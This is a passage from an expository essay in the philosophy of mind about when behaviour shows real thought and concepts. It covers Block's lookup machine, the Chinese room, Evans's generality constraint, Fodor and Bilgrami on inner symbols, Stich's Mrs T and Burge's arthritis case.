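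The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. Block argued that a thinking being could have senses that register only a finite number of different patterns, just as a newspaper photograph consists of a finite number of dots. Such a being could receive only a finite number of sequences of stimulation in a lifetime, so programmers could in principle list a response to each one and build a robot that behaved like a person in every situation.

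### A body run from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a body that looks human and behaves as a normal person would, although computers on Mars control its movements by radio. The computers work from a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human being with a given past would do in response to a given present stimulation.

If this body fills a glass at a tap, an interpreter who follows Davidson's rules will credit it with a desire for water and a belief about the tap. Her interpretation will keep working however long she watches. Yet nothing in the body or on Mars seems to want water. The arm moves only because an entry in the list specifies that movement. Peacocke used the case to argue that a scheme of beliefs and desires can fit everything a body does and still be false of it, because what produces the movements isn't organised as beliefs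 and desires would be.

Controlling the body remotely from Mars doesn't by itself rule out thought. If a living human brain on Mars controlled the body, and we ignore the signal delay, most people would say that someone was thinking about water, although they might disagree about where that person was. Remote control does, however, raise the question of whose thoughts they would be, which Block's machine does not. Even if the computers on Mars could think, the body might be only their puppet.

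### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against a different claim, that a computer running a certain kind of program literally understood stories. Some researchers made this claim about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this.

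Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which Chinese characters to hand out in response to others. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call some of the writing a "story", some "questions", and what Searle hands back "answers". With good enough rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. But Searle still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

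Searle's explanation was that the program deals only with the shapes of symbols, and nothing about their shapes gives them a meaning. Philosophers usually describe this using the terms original and derived intentionality. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, since it is about milk only because people use it that way. The shopper's thought that she needs milk is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it, which makes its intentionality original. Searle drew the same distinction in the paper, though not in these terms, when he wrote that the apparent intentionality of computers is "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users. Similarly, he thought we say that a thermostat perceives the temperature because we built it for a purpose and we extend our own intentionality to our tools.

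Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argues that natural selection designed our brains much as engineers design machines, so our own intentionality is derived too. But natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so if our thoughts have derived intentionality, they don't get it from an interpreter, as a shopping list does.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered human beings to be machines that do. He also allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. But he held that intentionality is a biological product, like milk, and depends on the causal powers of whatever produces it. On this view, a simulated brain doesn't understand stories, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

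The differences between the three cases become clearer if we replace the lists with a program that learns from a conversation and works out its replies. Block would have no objection in principle, since he expected any intelligent machine to have mechanisms for learning and solving problems. It would also be much harder to deny that something was thinking about water when Peacocke's body went to the tap. Searle's argument would be unaffected, because he allowed the room to contain any program. Block and Peacocke object to how the behaviour is produced, whereas Searle objects that nothing in the room knows what the symbols mean.

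Block disagreed with Searle. He thought that a system in which people shuffle symbols could be intelligent, provided that its states were causally related to one another as our mental states are. He also insisted that the mechanism needn't be human, arguing that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent merely because their psychology worked on different principles. His argument rules out one way of producing sensible behaviour as thinking, but leaves open how many others would count.

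### Thoughts with a part in common

A satisfactory account should also describe the right inner workings. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans made the best-known suggestion about concepts. It starts with a requirement that doesn't mention inner workings.

Someone who can think that the tap is dripping and that the kettle is hot can also think that the tap is hot and that the kettle is dripping. Lievers reports in *The Structure of Thoughts* that, for Evans, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be equipped to think that *a* is *G*, where *G* is any other property they have some idea of. Evans called this the generality constraint. It concerns what people are able to think, even if they never have a reason to think it.

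Ludwig (1994) explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* that Peacocke's version restricts the second thought to things that the concept could be true or false of. Someone who has the concepts DRIPPING and SEVEN doesn't have to be able to think that the number seven is dripping.

Peacocke also argued for the constraint. On his view, to have the concept HOT is to know what it would be for any given object to be hot. Someone who has that concept and can think about the kettle therefore knows all she needs to understand what it would be for the kettle to be hot, so she can think that it is. Evans had argued from what it takes to think about an object, which on his account involves thinking of it as one among many objects that differ from one another in certain basic ways. Lievers reports Peacocke's complaint that Evans's argument depends on a questionable theory of identity, but finds Peacocke's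 alternative too abstract because it treats the connection between thought and perception as an afterthought. Some philosophers accept only a weaker version of the constraint. *The Generality of Particular Thought*, for example, defends one and raises objections to the arguments for Evans's strong version.

An interpretivist could accept this constraint, since it describes a pattern of abilities that an interpreter can look for in what people say and do. But Evans thought the pattern needed an explanation. If someone can think both that John is happy and that Harry is happy, this should be because she uses the same ability each time, and that ability should have a single basis in her. Otherwise it would be a coincidence that she can think both.

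In a 1981 paper on the understanding of language, Evans explained what a single basis would involve, using a language of ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy", which combine into a hundred sentences. Two people might both use all hundred correctly, although one has learned the twenty words and how to combine them, while the other has learned each sentence separately, as a tourist might learn phrases from a book. We could describe what either speaker knows by listing the hundred sentences with their meanings, or by giving the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both descriptions fit what the two speakers say, but Evans held that the right description for each speaker also has to match how their understanding is causally organised. Wright (1986) summarises this as the requirement that a theory of meaning be sensitive to the causal structure of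 the physical states behind a speaker's dispositions.

The organisation affects what a speaker can learn from a new sentence and what she would lose through injury. Suppose both speakers hear a new name, Jane, in the sentence "Jane is bald", and someone tells them what the sentence means. The speaker who knows the words can now understand nine more sentences, including "Jane is happy", while the phrase-learner understands only "Jane is bald". If an injury destroys the first speaker's grasp of "is happy", she will lose ten of the original sentences together, whereas the phrase-learner has no state whose loss would remove just those ten.

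Block's machine resembles the phrase-learner. Countless branches of its tree contain replies about ice, but they have nothing in common inside the machine. If we erased the branch about astronauts and ice on the Moon, the other branches wouldn't change. The programmers could write branches in which the machine appeared to learn the name "Jane" and then used it properly, so even behaviour that looks like learning wouldn't show whether replies have a common basis. The machine's replies fit the pattern that the generality constraint describes, but the machine lacks the common basis that Evans wanted to explain that pattern.

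Evans's requirement gives a more definite reason than the toaster comparison for denying that the machine has concepts. A concept is supposed to be a component that recurs in different thoughts, and nothing in the machine recurs in the right way. But the requirement assumes that talk about abilities is talk about causes. Gilbert Ryle, who attacked the idea that intelligent action needs hidden mental causes in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), would have rejected that assumption. As Block describes Ryle's view, someone who calls glass brittle is only saying that it breaks easily, not naming something that causes it to break. Someone who thought of concepts this way would say that the two speakers have the same concepts but acquired them differently.

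Evans's view is also in some tension with that of Bilgrami, who denied that thoughts contain concepts that stay the same across contexts. Evans could say that the chemist exercises a single ability when she drinks a glass of water and when she splits water into gases. The two views are compatible if that ability is a lasting state that gives her access to everything she knows about water, and she uses a different part of that knowledge for each action.

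### What interpretivists can say

The simplest reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Twenty turns of conversation, with 10,000 choices at each, would require 10⁸⁰ paths, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that keeps up a long and varied conversation must therefore produce its replies in some other way.

Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, and could then store the whole tree in a space the size of a head, perhaps with the help of creatures no bigger than electrons.

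This answer works against the constitutive reading but not the evidential one. A single possible counterexample would refute the constitutive reading. But if behaviour is only evidence of understanding, we don't have to rule out a machine that could exist only where matter is infinitely divisible, just as a doctor doesn't have to rule out every imaginable cause of a fever.

Smaller tricks are a more practical concern. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by searching for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block reports that it had about two hundred lines of code, and that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. He suggests that a limited set of stored conversations, combined with tricks like these, might do as well as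 most people in a long test, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. How much we can learn from a conversation therefore depends on how long and searching it is.

Even Searle accepted that behaviour is evidence. If a robot behaved just like a human being, he wrote, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would withdraw the attribution if we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. When critics asked how he knew that other people understood anything, he replied that his question was what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it.

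An interpretivist who wants to keep the constitutive reading could accept that Block's machine has thoughts. Anyone who believes that a solid piece of balsa wood would have opinions about dungarees if it acted as though it did would find it hard to deny the same of the machine. The machine's replies also seem to pass Dennett's test for real patterns, because a short description of Aunt Bertha's opinions and habits would predict an astronomical number of them. But we usually suppose that people's beliefs help cause what they say. Even if the machine believes that ice must melt before anyone can drink it, that belief plays no part in producing the reply about the astronaut.

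Dennett preferred to add a condition. At a conference in 1978, he objected that intelligence includes avoiding a combinatorial explosion, in which the resources a task requires multiply with every extra step. On this amended view, being intelligent means responding sensibly without using a method that explodes in this way. People presumably meet this condition, but the machine doesn't.

Block regarded this as conceding the point, because the new condition concerns how an agent produces its behaviour. He also thought the condition didn't work. If intelligence requires only *postponing* the explosion for long enough, some version of the machine might qualify. If it requires *avoiding* the explosion altogether, human beings might not, since our own methods may only postpone it. Block also described other machines that would meet the condition, including one that computes the path of every particle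 in a person's body and moves a robot accordingly. He thought this machine would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking, though he admitted he hadn't fully argued for this. His verdict is much less convincing here than it was for the tree, because a detailed enough simulation of a brain would have parts that corresponded to the person's memories and beliefs, and changing one of them would affect many different responses, as Evans required.

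Block is right that the amendment gives up the pure view, on which only behaviour matters. But Lewis never held that view, since his interpreter knew about Karl's inner workings from the start. An interpretivist can follow Lewis and still say that correct interpretation settles what an agent thinks, as long as the interpreter knows about more than the agent's behaviour.

Neither the size of the tree nor Dennett's condition is an answer to Searle, because his room runs an ordinary program. The standard answer, known as the systems reply, is that the person in the room is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system, rather than the person, understands Chinese.

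Searle responded by imagining that he memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. He still understands no Chinese. He inferred that the system doesn't either, because everything in it is now inside him.

That inference isn't valid, because something can go on inside a person without being something the person does or knows about. Suppose we ask the system in Chinese whether it likes hamburgers, and it answers that it gave them up years ago. Searle may love hamburgers, and he has no idea that anyone has mentioned them. An interpreter would have to credit the Chinese speaker with different beliefs and desires from the English speaker, even though both use the same brain. Defenders of the systems reply only have to show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the system doesn't understand it. Searle complained that they merely assume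 the system understands, which would be a fair objection if they were arguing that it does.

Searle's better point is that every symbol in the room gets its meaning from people outside. One response, the robot reply, is to connect the program to a camera and mechanical limbs, so that some of the symbols have regular causal relations to things in the world. Searle answered that the person inside would receive only more meaningless symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. But he is again inferring what the whole system lacks from what one part of it doesn't know.

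### One name for two conceptions

Fodor thought that causal relations of this kind could give inner symbols their meaning. As Bilgrami describes the theory, a symbol in someone's head means *horse* because horses cause it to occur, and would cause it in a range of other circumstances. Fodor added complicated refinements to allow for mistakes. If the theory is right, the symbol's meaning doesn't depend on an interpreter or on the person's other symbols. We could then, in principle, find out which concepts someone has by listing their inner symbols and tracing what causes each one.

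Pierre is a problem for this theory because his two names for London respond to the same city. Fodor proposed that Pierre has two inner symbols, LONDON and LONDRES, which stand for the same city but differ in form. This difference was meant to explain why Pierre treats the two symbols differently, without appealing to two conceptions of the city.

Bilgrami tests this solution against another of Kripke's examples. A man called Peter hears about a famous pianist called Paderewski, and later about a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians have any gift for music, so he wrongly assumes that they are two men who share a name. He is willing to say both "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent". Peter is no more irrational than Pierre, so a charitable interpreter should credit him with two conceptions, even though he has only one name.

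Fodor could answer that Peter must have two symbols in his inner language, perhaps PADEREWSKI₁ and PADEREWSKI₂, although he pronounces them alike. Bilgrami asks what justifies this claim. We have not observed two symbols in Peter's head, but suppose they are there because he refuses to infer that the prime minister could play the piano. If a person's inferences can reveal two conceptions behind one spoken name, they could also reveal two behind one inner symbol. Fodor would then have to introduce further symbols, and the same problem could arise for each of those. Bilgrami concludes that the count of symbols follows from the inferences.

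Fodor might reply that scientists could identify the symbols independently, from the physical arrangement of the brain. Bilgrami allows that syntax may be identified this way, but thinks it would then be the wrong basis for judging whether Peter is rational. If a scan showed a single symbol, Fodor would have to say that Peter has only one concept of Paderewski and really does contradict himself. Bilgrami argues that Fodor could insist on this only by assuming in advance that physical types in the brain match types of thought perfectly, an assumption Fodor rejected in his earlier work.

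The match can also fail because the same mental picture can express different concepts. Rives (2005), in a thesis on concepts, reports Georges Rey's example of two people who both picture bustling boulevards, one to think about cities and the other to think about pollution. Someone who knew only what each person pictured could not tell which concept the picture expressed.

Fodor could defend his view better by counting two symbols as the same only if the mind's processes treat them in the same way. Peter must then have two symbols, because something in him keeps what he knows about the pianist from affecting what he concludes about the politician. New puzzles could no longer arise, since any failure to connect the two bodies of information would count as a difference between symbols. But this distinguishes symbols by what they do, as Bilgrami recommends. Bilgrami argues that a symbol's role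 in inference involves other beliefs, which leads to some of the holism Fodor wanted to avoid.

The argument therefore limits appeals to inner structure. We can't count an agent's concepts by listing its symbols before asking how it reasons, and the same should apply to research on the insides of language models. Evans's requirement is compatible with this limit because it doesn't involve such a list. An interpreter first proposes, from what a speaker says and infers, that certain thoughts share the concept HAPPY. A scientist can then investigate whether a single state contributes to all of those thoughts. There may be no such state, and in the phrase-learner there would be none.

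Bilgrami's argument also depends on what counts as an inference. If an agent makes an inference whenever it says one thing and then another, Block's machine makes as many inferences as Aunt Bertha, and the argument gives us no reason to deny that the machine has her concepts. But when we say that an agent inferred something, we normally mean that accepting one thing led it to accept another, which is a claim about causes inside the agent. Bilgrami himself appeals to the functional roles of mental states, which he describes partly in terms of their relations to other inner states. If inferences are causal in this sense, an interpreter who asks whether Peter has one concept of Paderewski or two is asking about his inner workings, even if his words and actions are her only evidence.

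## How far an agent's attitudes must hang together

When we credit someone with one belief, we rely on their having many others. The chemist's belief that water contains hydrogen explains what she does with the jar only because she also has beliefs about batteries and gases. But we still credit people with beliefs when they forget things and contradict themselves. How much can someone forget or contradict before we should withdraw a particular attribution?

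### A belief with almost nothing around it

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich described Mrs T, a real woman who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still told the story and explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't tell the Senate from the House of Representatives, and eventually she no longer knew what a president did or who George Washington was.

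Some weeks before she died, Mrs T could still say with confidence that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead. She couldn't say what an assassination was, whether an assassinated person dies, or what dying is. When the questioner asked whether she had died herself, she said she didn't remember what that was.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly everyone said no. This is a problem for theories that identify a belief by what it would do in combination with other possible states. Suppose that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, and that the illness erased Mrs T's sentences until "McKinley was assassinated" was almost the only one left. That sentence would still combine with others as it did before, so if someone restored "Assassinated people die", she would infer that McKinley was dead. These theories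 therefore imply that she never lost the belief. Stich concluded that when we ordinarily attribute a belief, we also consider which other beliefs the person actually has.

Some of Stich's other cases are less clear. Suppose a man called Paul somehow acquires a single sentence from the physics of the distant future, about hydrogen atoms being "negentropy flowers". Even if he said it aloud, we would hardly count it as a belief. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was strongly inclined to think the boy's belief was very different from a physicist's. If those future physicists, with their strange theory of hydrogen, said the *Hindenburg* airship exploded because it was full of hydrogen, would they share our belief? Stich found that most people want to answer both yes and no.

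Large differences between people sometimes hardly affect whether we say they share a belief. If we tell Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a person with normal senses that there is a cat in the next room, we naturally say that they come to believe the same thing, although only one of them could check by looking. But Stich found that many people become uneasy about saying this when an example draws attention to a believer's blindness. Which differences matter seems to depend on the conversation we are having.

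### Whether forgetting destroyed the belief

Fodor agreed that Mrs T had forgotten a great deal about death and had stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. He objected that nobody had shown she lost the belief *because* she forgot the other things. The illness might have destroyed all these beliefs separately, and if so, her case would not support holism.

Fodor favoured atomism, which Bilgrami explains as the view that someone could have just one belief. Fodor also thought that anyone who rejects atomism ends up a holist, who thinks that each of a person's beliefs depends on most or all of the others. Mrs T is about the closest real case to someone with a single belief about a subject.

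In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas answers that Fodor is looking for a cause when holists are making a claim about identity. Changes in Mrs T's brain presumably caused the whole decline. Holists needn't add that losing the connections then caused her to lose the belief, because on their view being that belief just is having those connections. Malpas compares this with the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's account of words. If a speaker can no longer make "b" and "p" sound different, "back" and "pack" become the same spoken word in her speech, and this is the same event as losing the difference in sound.

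This explains why holists don't need the causal evidence that Fodor asked for, but it doesn't show that holism is true. Malpas grants that cases like Mrs T's only illustrate how attributions depend on one another. Stich's simplified version of the case supports holism better, because the inner sentence survives and only related sentences disappear. If Mrs T has lost the belief, the loss of those related sentences seems to be the only explanation.

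Fodor could still resist holism and reach the same verdict on Mrs T. On his theory, a symbol means *assassination* because of its causal relations with assassinations, and Mrs T could probably no longer recognise one. Her other beliefs might have mattered only because they kept the symbol causally connected to the world. In practice, an interpreter who accepted Fodor's theory would ask her much the same questions as a holist would. They would disagree about whether her answers were evidence of the belief or showed something about what having the belief consists in.

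### Smith and the South Pole

Mrs T has too few beliefs about McKinley, but the ones she has don't conflict. Malpas invented a speaker, Smith, who has the opposite problem. Smith says that there is nothing but snow at the South Pole, that snow is white, and that the ground there is covered in green. She also says that the South Pole is north of Australia, that Australia is its capital city, and that it is an imaginary place. We would first wonder whether she was joking or hadn't noticed that her statements conflict. Malpas asks us to suppose that no explanation of this kind works.

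Smith needs money, so she takes a job painting a garden fence white. She pulls up the flower beds and heaps the flowers over the car. Then she runs down the street with a daffodil in her hand, shouting that she will meet everyone at the South Pole. The authorities later find her wrestling with a mannequin in a shop window.

If a speaker holds one belief, that is normally evidence against her holding another that obviously conflicts with it. But the interpreter has no reason, even from Smith's behaviour, to keep one of the conflicting beliefs and drop the other. Malpas concludes that if the incoherence became extreme enough, we would have to stop treating Smith as a very irrational believer and say that she didn't believe, mean or intentionally do anything.

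Malpas admits it is hard to describe anyone so incoherent, because we would struggle to recognise their movements as actions. Smith, as the story describes her, is less incoherent than that. She can find the flower beds and run along a street, so she seems to have some true beliefs about her surroundings. When we say she shouted that she would meet people, we have already interpreted her words. Her case therefore supports the more limited conclusion that we can't say what she believes about the South Pole.

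### Living with contradictions

Ordinary people are far from completely consistent. They learn new things without working out all the consequences, and nobody can survey all their own beliefs at once. Malpas also argues that no belief or desire is irrational by itself. Wanting to drink paint, for example, would make sense in someone who believed that paint lowers cholesterol. For Malpas, coherence includes these supporting relations between attitudes as well as the absence of contradictions.

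An agent can therefore have conflicting beliefs as long as it generally tries to sort out the conflicts it discovers. On Malpas's view, if a creature never tried to do this, we would have reason to doubt that it had the conflicting beliefs in the first place, so this isn't a rule that believers decide to follow. Davidson thought that how much inconsistency we can make sense of is a matter of degree, and Malpas adds that nobody can set the limit before interpretation begins.

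But some people know about a conflict and don't resolve it. Suppose a man believes that he should keep to his diet, and still believes it as he orders a pudding. Davidson suggested that the mind is partitioned into overlapping territories. The attitudes within each territory fit together, and irrationality arises when attitudes from different territories conflict. The man's love of food gives him a good reason to order the pudding, and his worries about his heart give him a good reason not to. An interpreter can make sense of each set of attitudes, even if she can't make sense of his holding both. Davidson accepted that this account doesn't fully reconcile irrationality with holism. According to Malpas, we shouldn't expect it to, since a full reconciliation would imply that the man was never really irrational.

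An interpreter can always add more partitions, even giving Smith a separate territory for each sentence so that every territory is consistent. The same method would excuse any language model that contradicts itself. To prevent this, we should accept a partition only if the attitudes inside it together explain what the agent does in a range of situations. The dieter's love of food also explains which restaurants he chooses and why he skips lunch before going to a good one. A territory that contained only Smith's belief that Australia is a capital city wouldn't explain anything else she does.

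### Projects and horizons

Malpas prefers to speak of projects instead of territories. A project is whatever an agent is engaged in, such as making a chair or trying to understand a remark. Its *horizon* is the background of beliefs, skills and expectations that the agent relies on while doing it. The term comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who pointed out that when we look at a table, we see only some of its sides but have expectations about the rest.

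Malpas describes a carpenter who has assembled the base and legs of a chair and is about to start on the back. She relies on her chisels being sharp and her glue holding, but won't think much about either unless something goes wrong. She then discovers that the timber for the back has warped. She can't find a suitable replacement, so she may change the design or make a stool instead. Her beliefs hang together in the sense that learning one new fact changes what she plans to do. If she had called the timber useless and then carried on fitting it, we would wonder whether she really thought it useless, or whether she was trying to make a chair at all.

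Malpas holds that coherence matters most within a project, because a project breaks down without it. A carpenter's working knowledge of wood may conflict with something she remembers from a school lesson about trees. If she never needs both at once, the conflict may never affect what she does, and neither she nor an interpreter may notice it. Malpas acknowledges that this view resembles Bilgrami's locality thesis.

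Interpretation is just as limited. In Malpas's examples, someone may understand a few sentences of Greek without speaking it fluently, or know what a friend thinks about God without knowing what the friend thinks of his accountant. A customer discussing apples with a greengrocer relies on many beliefs about fruit and shops, most of which never come up. She could examine some of them, but only while relying on others. Malpas concludes that completely interpreting someone is impossible in principle, even with unlimited time.

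That is awkward for interpretivists who say that a person's beliefs are whatever a fully informed interpreter would find. Lewis's imaginary interpreter was to consider complete solutions for Karl. An interpretivist who agrees with Malpas could say instead that each of Karl's beliefs would appear in some partial interpretation that further evidence would not overturn.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that holism would make it impossible to understand a language. If what each name and predicate refers to depended on what all the others refer to, anyone who understood the language would have to work them all out together, which no human being could do. Malpas replies that nobody needs to, because we interpret particular remarks for particular purposes, using assumptions that cover only a small part of the speaker's language.

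This is a fair description of what people do, but it isn't obvious that a holist can use it as a reply. If a belief's identity depends on all its connections, an interpreter who has traced only a few of them seems not to know which belief it is. Malpas deals with this by treating holism as a constraint on how interpretations fit together. Each partial interpretation has to agree with the others it connects with, and we may have to revise it as we learn more. This holism is weaker than the kind that makes every belief count towards every concept. It also partly accommodates Dummett, who, on Bilgrami's account, held that we can add to part of a language without changing what was already there.

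### No core beneath the connections

If each action draws on only part of what an agent believes, what makes all the parts belong to one agent? Malpas (1998) responded to Bilgrami's book in *Unity, locality and agency*, and later gave the same title to a chapter of *Place and Experience*. "Unity" here refers to the coherence of an agent, not to Bilgrami's thesis that there is only one kind of content. In the chapter, Malpas argues that being a subject depends on having a system of connected mental states, and that there is no simpler underlying self around which those states are organised.

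A person is then what Malpas calls an imperfect unity. We might even reinterpret one person's apparent attitudes and behaviour as belonging to two people, and there might be no single answer to how many people there are. Searle could be an example once he has memorised the rules of the Chinese room, because the Chinese speaker's attitudes would hardly be connected with his own.

An agent's mental states are connected with its actions as well as with one another. The dieter can keep his thoughts about food apart from his thoughts about his heart until the waiter arrives, but then he has to order the pudding or go without. Action therefore connects separate projects, because one body can't carry out incompatible plans at once. Malpas holds that a person must have a body, because a person must be somewhere in the world, though the body could be made of metal and plastic.

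An agent's surroundings matter too, because beliefs can fit together perfectly without determining what they are about. In another of Stich's examples, Tom has heard a few facts about President Eisenhower, always under the nickname "Ike". Dick, who lives in Victorian England, has heard the same things about Reginald Angell-James, a public figure of his day also known as Ike. Each of Tom's beliefs about "Ike" matches one of Dick's, yet when each says that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf, most people judge that they are expressing different beliefs.

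Malpas can accept this judgement because he thinks an agent's relations to things and to other people help make a belief what it is. The carpenter's beliefs are about a particular piece of timber partly because she is handling it. Tom has never met Eisenhower, so his connection to Eisenhower depends on other people who have talked about him.

Someone who agrees with Evans might say that the brain states that keep an agent's thoughts connected are a core. Malpas could accept that these states cause the connections, just as damage to Mrs T's brain caused the connections between her thoughts to fail, but deny that an agent's coherence consists in those states. This would not satisfy Evans, who holds that the causal organisation also helps determine what a speaker understands.

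### A graded test for Mrs T

These cases suggest a test that comes in degrees. We take the behaviour that an attribution is meant to explain and ask what else the agent would have to infer or do if the attribution were correct. If she can't, we should withdraw it and look for a weaker attribution that explains the same behaviour. If she can, the attribution stands for that purpose, and we can apply it more generally as we find her relying on the belief in other situations. A contradiction counts against the attribution if it affects the connections that the belief needs, but it counts less if she tries to resolve it.

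The test helps explain why some of Mrs T's losses mattered more than others. After she forgot how long a president's term lasts, few people would have denied that she believed McKinley was assassinated. Most uses of that belief don't require knowing the length of his term, but almost all of them, including understanding why he needed a successor, require knowing that he is dead. This partly answers Fodor's complaint that nobody can say in a principled way which beliefs count towards a concept, although we still have to judge which uses are important.

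The table applies the test to some of the things we might say about Mrs T.

| Attribution | Evidence | Verdict | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her sixties, she believed that McKinley was assassinated | She told the story and explained its political effects | Stands | Little more is needed |
| She now believes that "He was assassinated" is the right answer to a question about McKinley | She gives this answer regularly | Stands | Whether she gives it when the question is worded differently |
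| She now has a belief about McKinley himself | She names him, but soon has to ask who the questioner means | Uncertain | Whether she can say anything else about him or recognise his photograph |
| She now believes that McKinley was assassinated | She can't connect assassination with death | Withdrawn | Whether a reminder brings back other memories of the event |
| She believes that she has forgotten things she used to know | She says so, and her other answers fit | Stands | Whether she asks for reminders or relies on notes |

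She says she used to know what happens to an assassinated person but doesn't remember now, and her other answers are consistent with this. Within the conversation, she seems to understand the difference between knowing something and having forgotten it. So although we should stop attributing the belief about McKinley to her, we have good reason to keep treating her as a thinker, a reason we would lack with the most extreme version of Smith.

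We should also be careful about concluding that she has no concept of death. The conversation tested only what she could say. If she found a dead bird in the garden, she might be sad and not expect it to fly away. She would then still have some grasp of death but be unable to connect it with the word "dying", and we could test whether she could relearn the connection.

Malpas says we could settle how to interpret Mrs T only by talking to her and trying to make sense of what she says and does. It would especially help to tell her that to assassinate someone is to murder them, and that people who are murdered die. If she replied that McKinley must be dead, that would show only that she could still reason and had perhaps acquired the belief again, because she could have worked it out from what she had just heard. But if she added that Theodore Roosevelt had taken over as president, which nobody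 had mentioned, that would be evidence that her old beliefs about the assassination had survived and that she had only been unable to access them.

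## Having a concept without fully understanding it

Mrs T could connect McKinley's assassination with almost nothing else she knew, but most people's gaps are smaller. Someone can know a lot about a subject and reason well about it while being wrong about what its central word means. We could say that this person has the ordinary concept but partly misunderstands it, or that they have a slightly different concept of their own. If the first description is right, we can correctly credit people with concepts they don't fully understand.

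### The pain in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) described a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

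Burge's argument has three steps. He first assumes that the patient had many beliefs about arthritis, including the false belief that he had it in his thigh.

In the second step, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he first mentions his fear to the doctor, everything that happens in his body is the same. He says and hears the same words, feels the same pains and has the same mental images. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other ailments, including the one in his thigh.

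The third step is that the man in this community has no beliefs about arthritis. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, no other word of his does, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the concept. We can call his broader concept THARTHRITIS. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tharthritis, whereas the first patient expressed a false belief about arthritis. Burge concluded that the contents of their beliefs differ only because their communities do. The difference would remain even if the patient died while describing his fear, so the doctor's correction doesn't create it.

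So neither a complete record of the patient's movements nor a scan of his brain would show which of the two concepts he has. Evans's requirement doesn't distinguish them either, since the same state explains both men's uses of "arthritis". An interpreter would have to know how other people use the word.

Many philosophers explain how people can have a concept without fully understanding it by saying that they defer to experts. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, gives an example that goes back to Putnam. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still mean that a tree is an elm when he says there is an elm in the garden, because he intends to defer to people who can tell them apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, philosophers commonly rejected Burge's view at first, but few still did by the early twenty-first century.

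Burge requires a minimum of competence as well as a willingness to defer, as Andrés Balsera (2011) points out in *Un examen del trilema de Akeel Bilgrami desde el externismo social*. Suppose that Pedro says green is a delicious colour, or that María calls brake fluid "unfading" and admits that she has no idea what the word means. We wouldn't credit Pedro with GREEN or María with UNFADING, however willing they were to defer. Having a concept is all or nothing, although people above the minimum can be more or less competent with it. This explains how two people can argue about what marriage is, which they can do only if they share the concept of marriage.

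People are often wrong about diseases without misunderstanding any concept, and the patient's mistake could be of this kind. The doctor's reply counts against this, since the patient could have found the same correction in any dictionary. But the two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart. Andrés Balsera notes that Burge professed not to know whether someone who denies that verbal agreements are contracts misunderstands "contract" or is wrong about the nature of contracts. If the patient's mistake is purely factual, Burge may still be right that the community affects what the patient thinks, but the case no longer shows that someone can have a concept he misunderstands.

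### Davidson's gout

Davidson once made a similar mistake. He thought that arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and didn't know that gout counts as arthritis. So when a doctor told him, wrongly, that he had gout, he didn't conclude that he had arthritis.

Suppose Davidson and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both say "Carl has arthritis". On Burge's view they express the same belief, but Davidson denied this. Someone reporting their opinions to a doctor who was trying to diagnose Carl by telephone would add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson took the need for this addition to show that the plain report wasn't quite right. He thought we often repeat a speaker's words out of laziness, when the difference matters little.

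Burge can reply, as Davidson recognised, that the plain report is true but misleading. If a friend whose watch is slow promises to arrive at six, anyone passing on the promise should mention the watch, but it is still true that she promised to come at six. Smith's addition even seems to favour Burge, because it credits Davidson with a false belief about arthritis, which he could hold only if he had the concept. Davidson answered that the content of one belief depends on the contents of others, so his views about calcium affect what he believes about Carl. This answer will persuade only people who already accept a fairly strong holism.

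Davidson also objected that Burge's view makes it too easy to be wrong about one's own mind. Burge thought that partial understanding is common, or even normal, for a large number of words. If so, Davidson argued, people must often be wrong about what they believe, whereas we normally know what we believe without any evidence.

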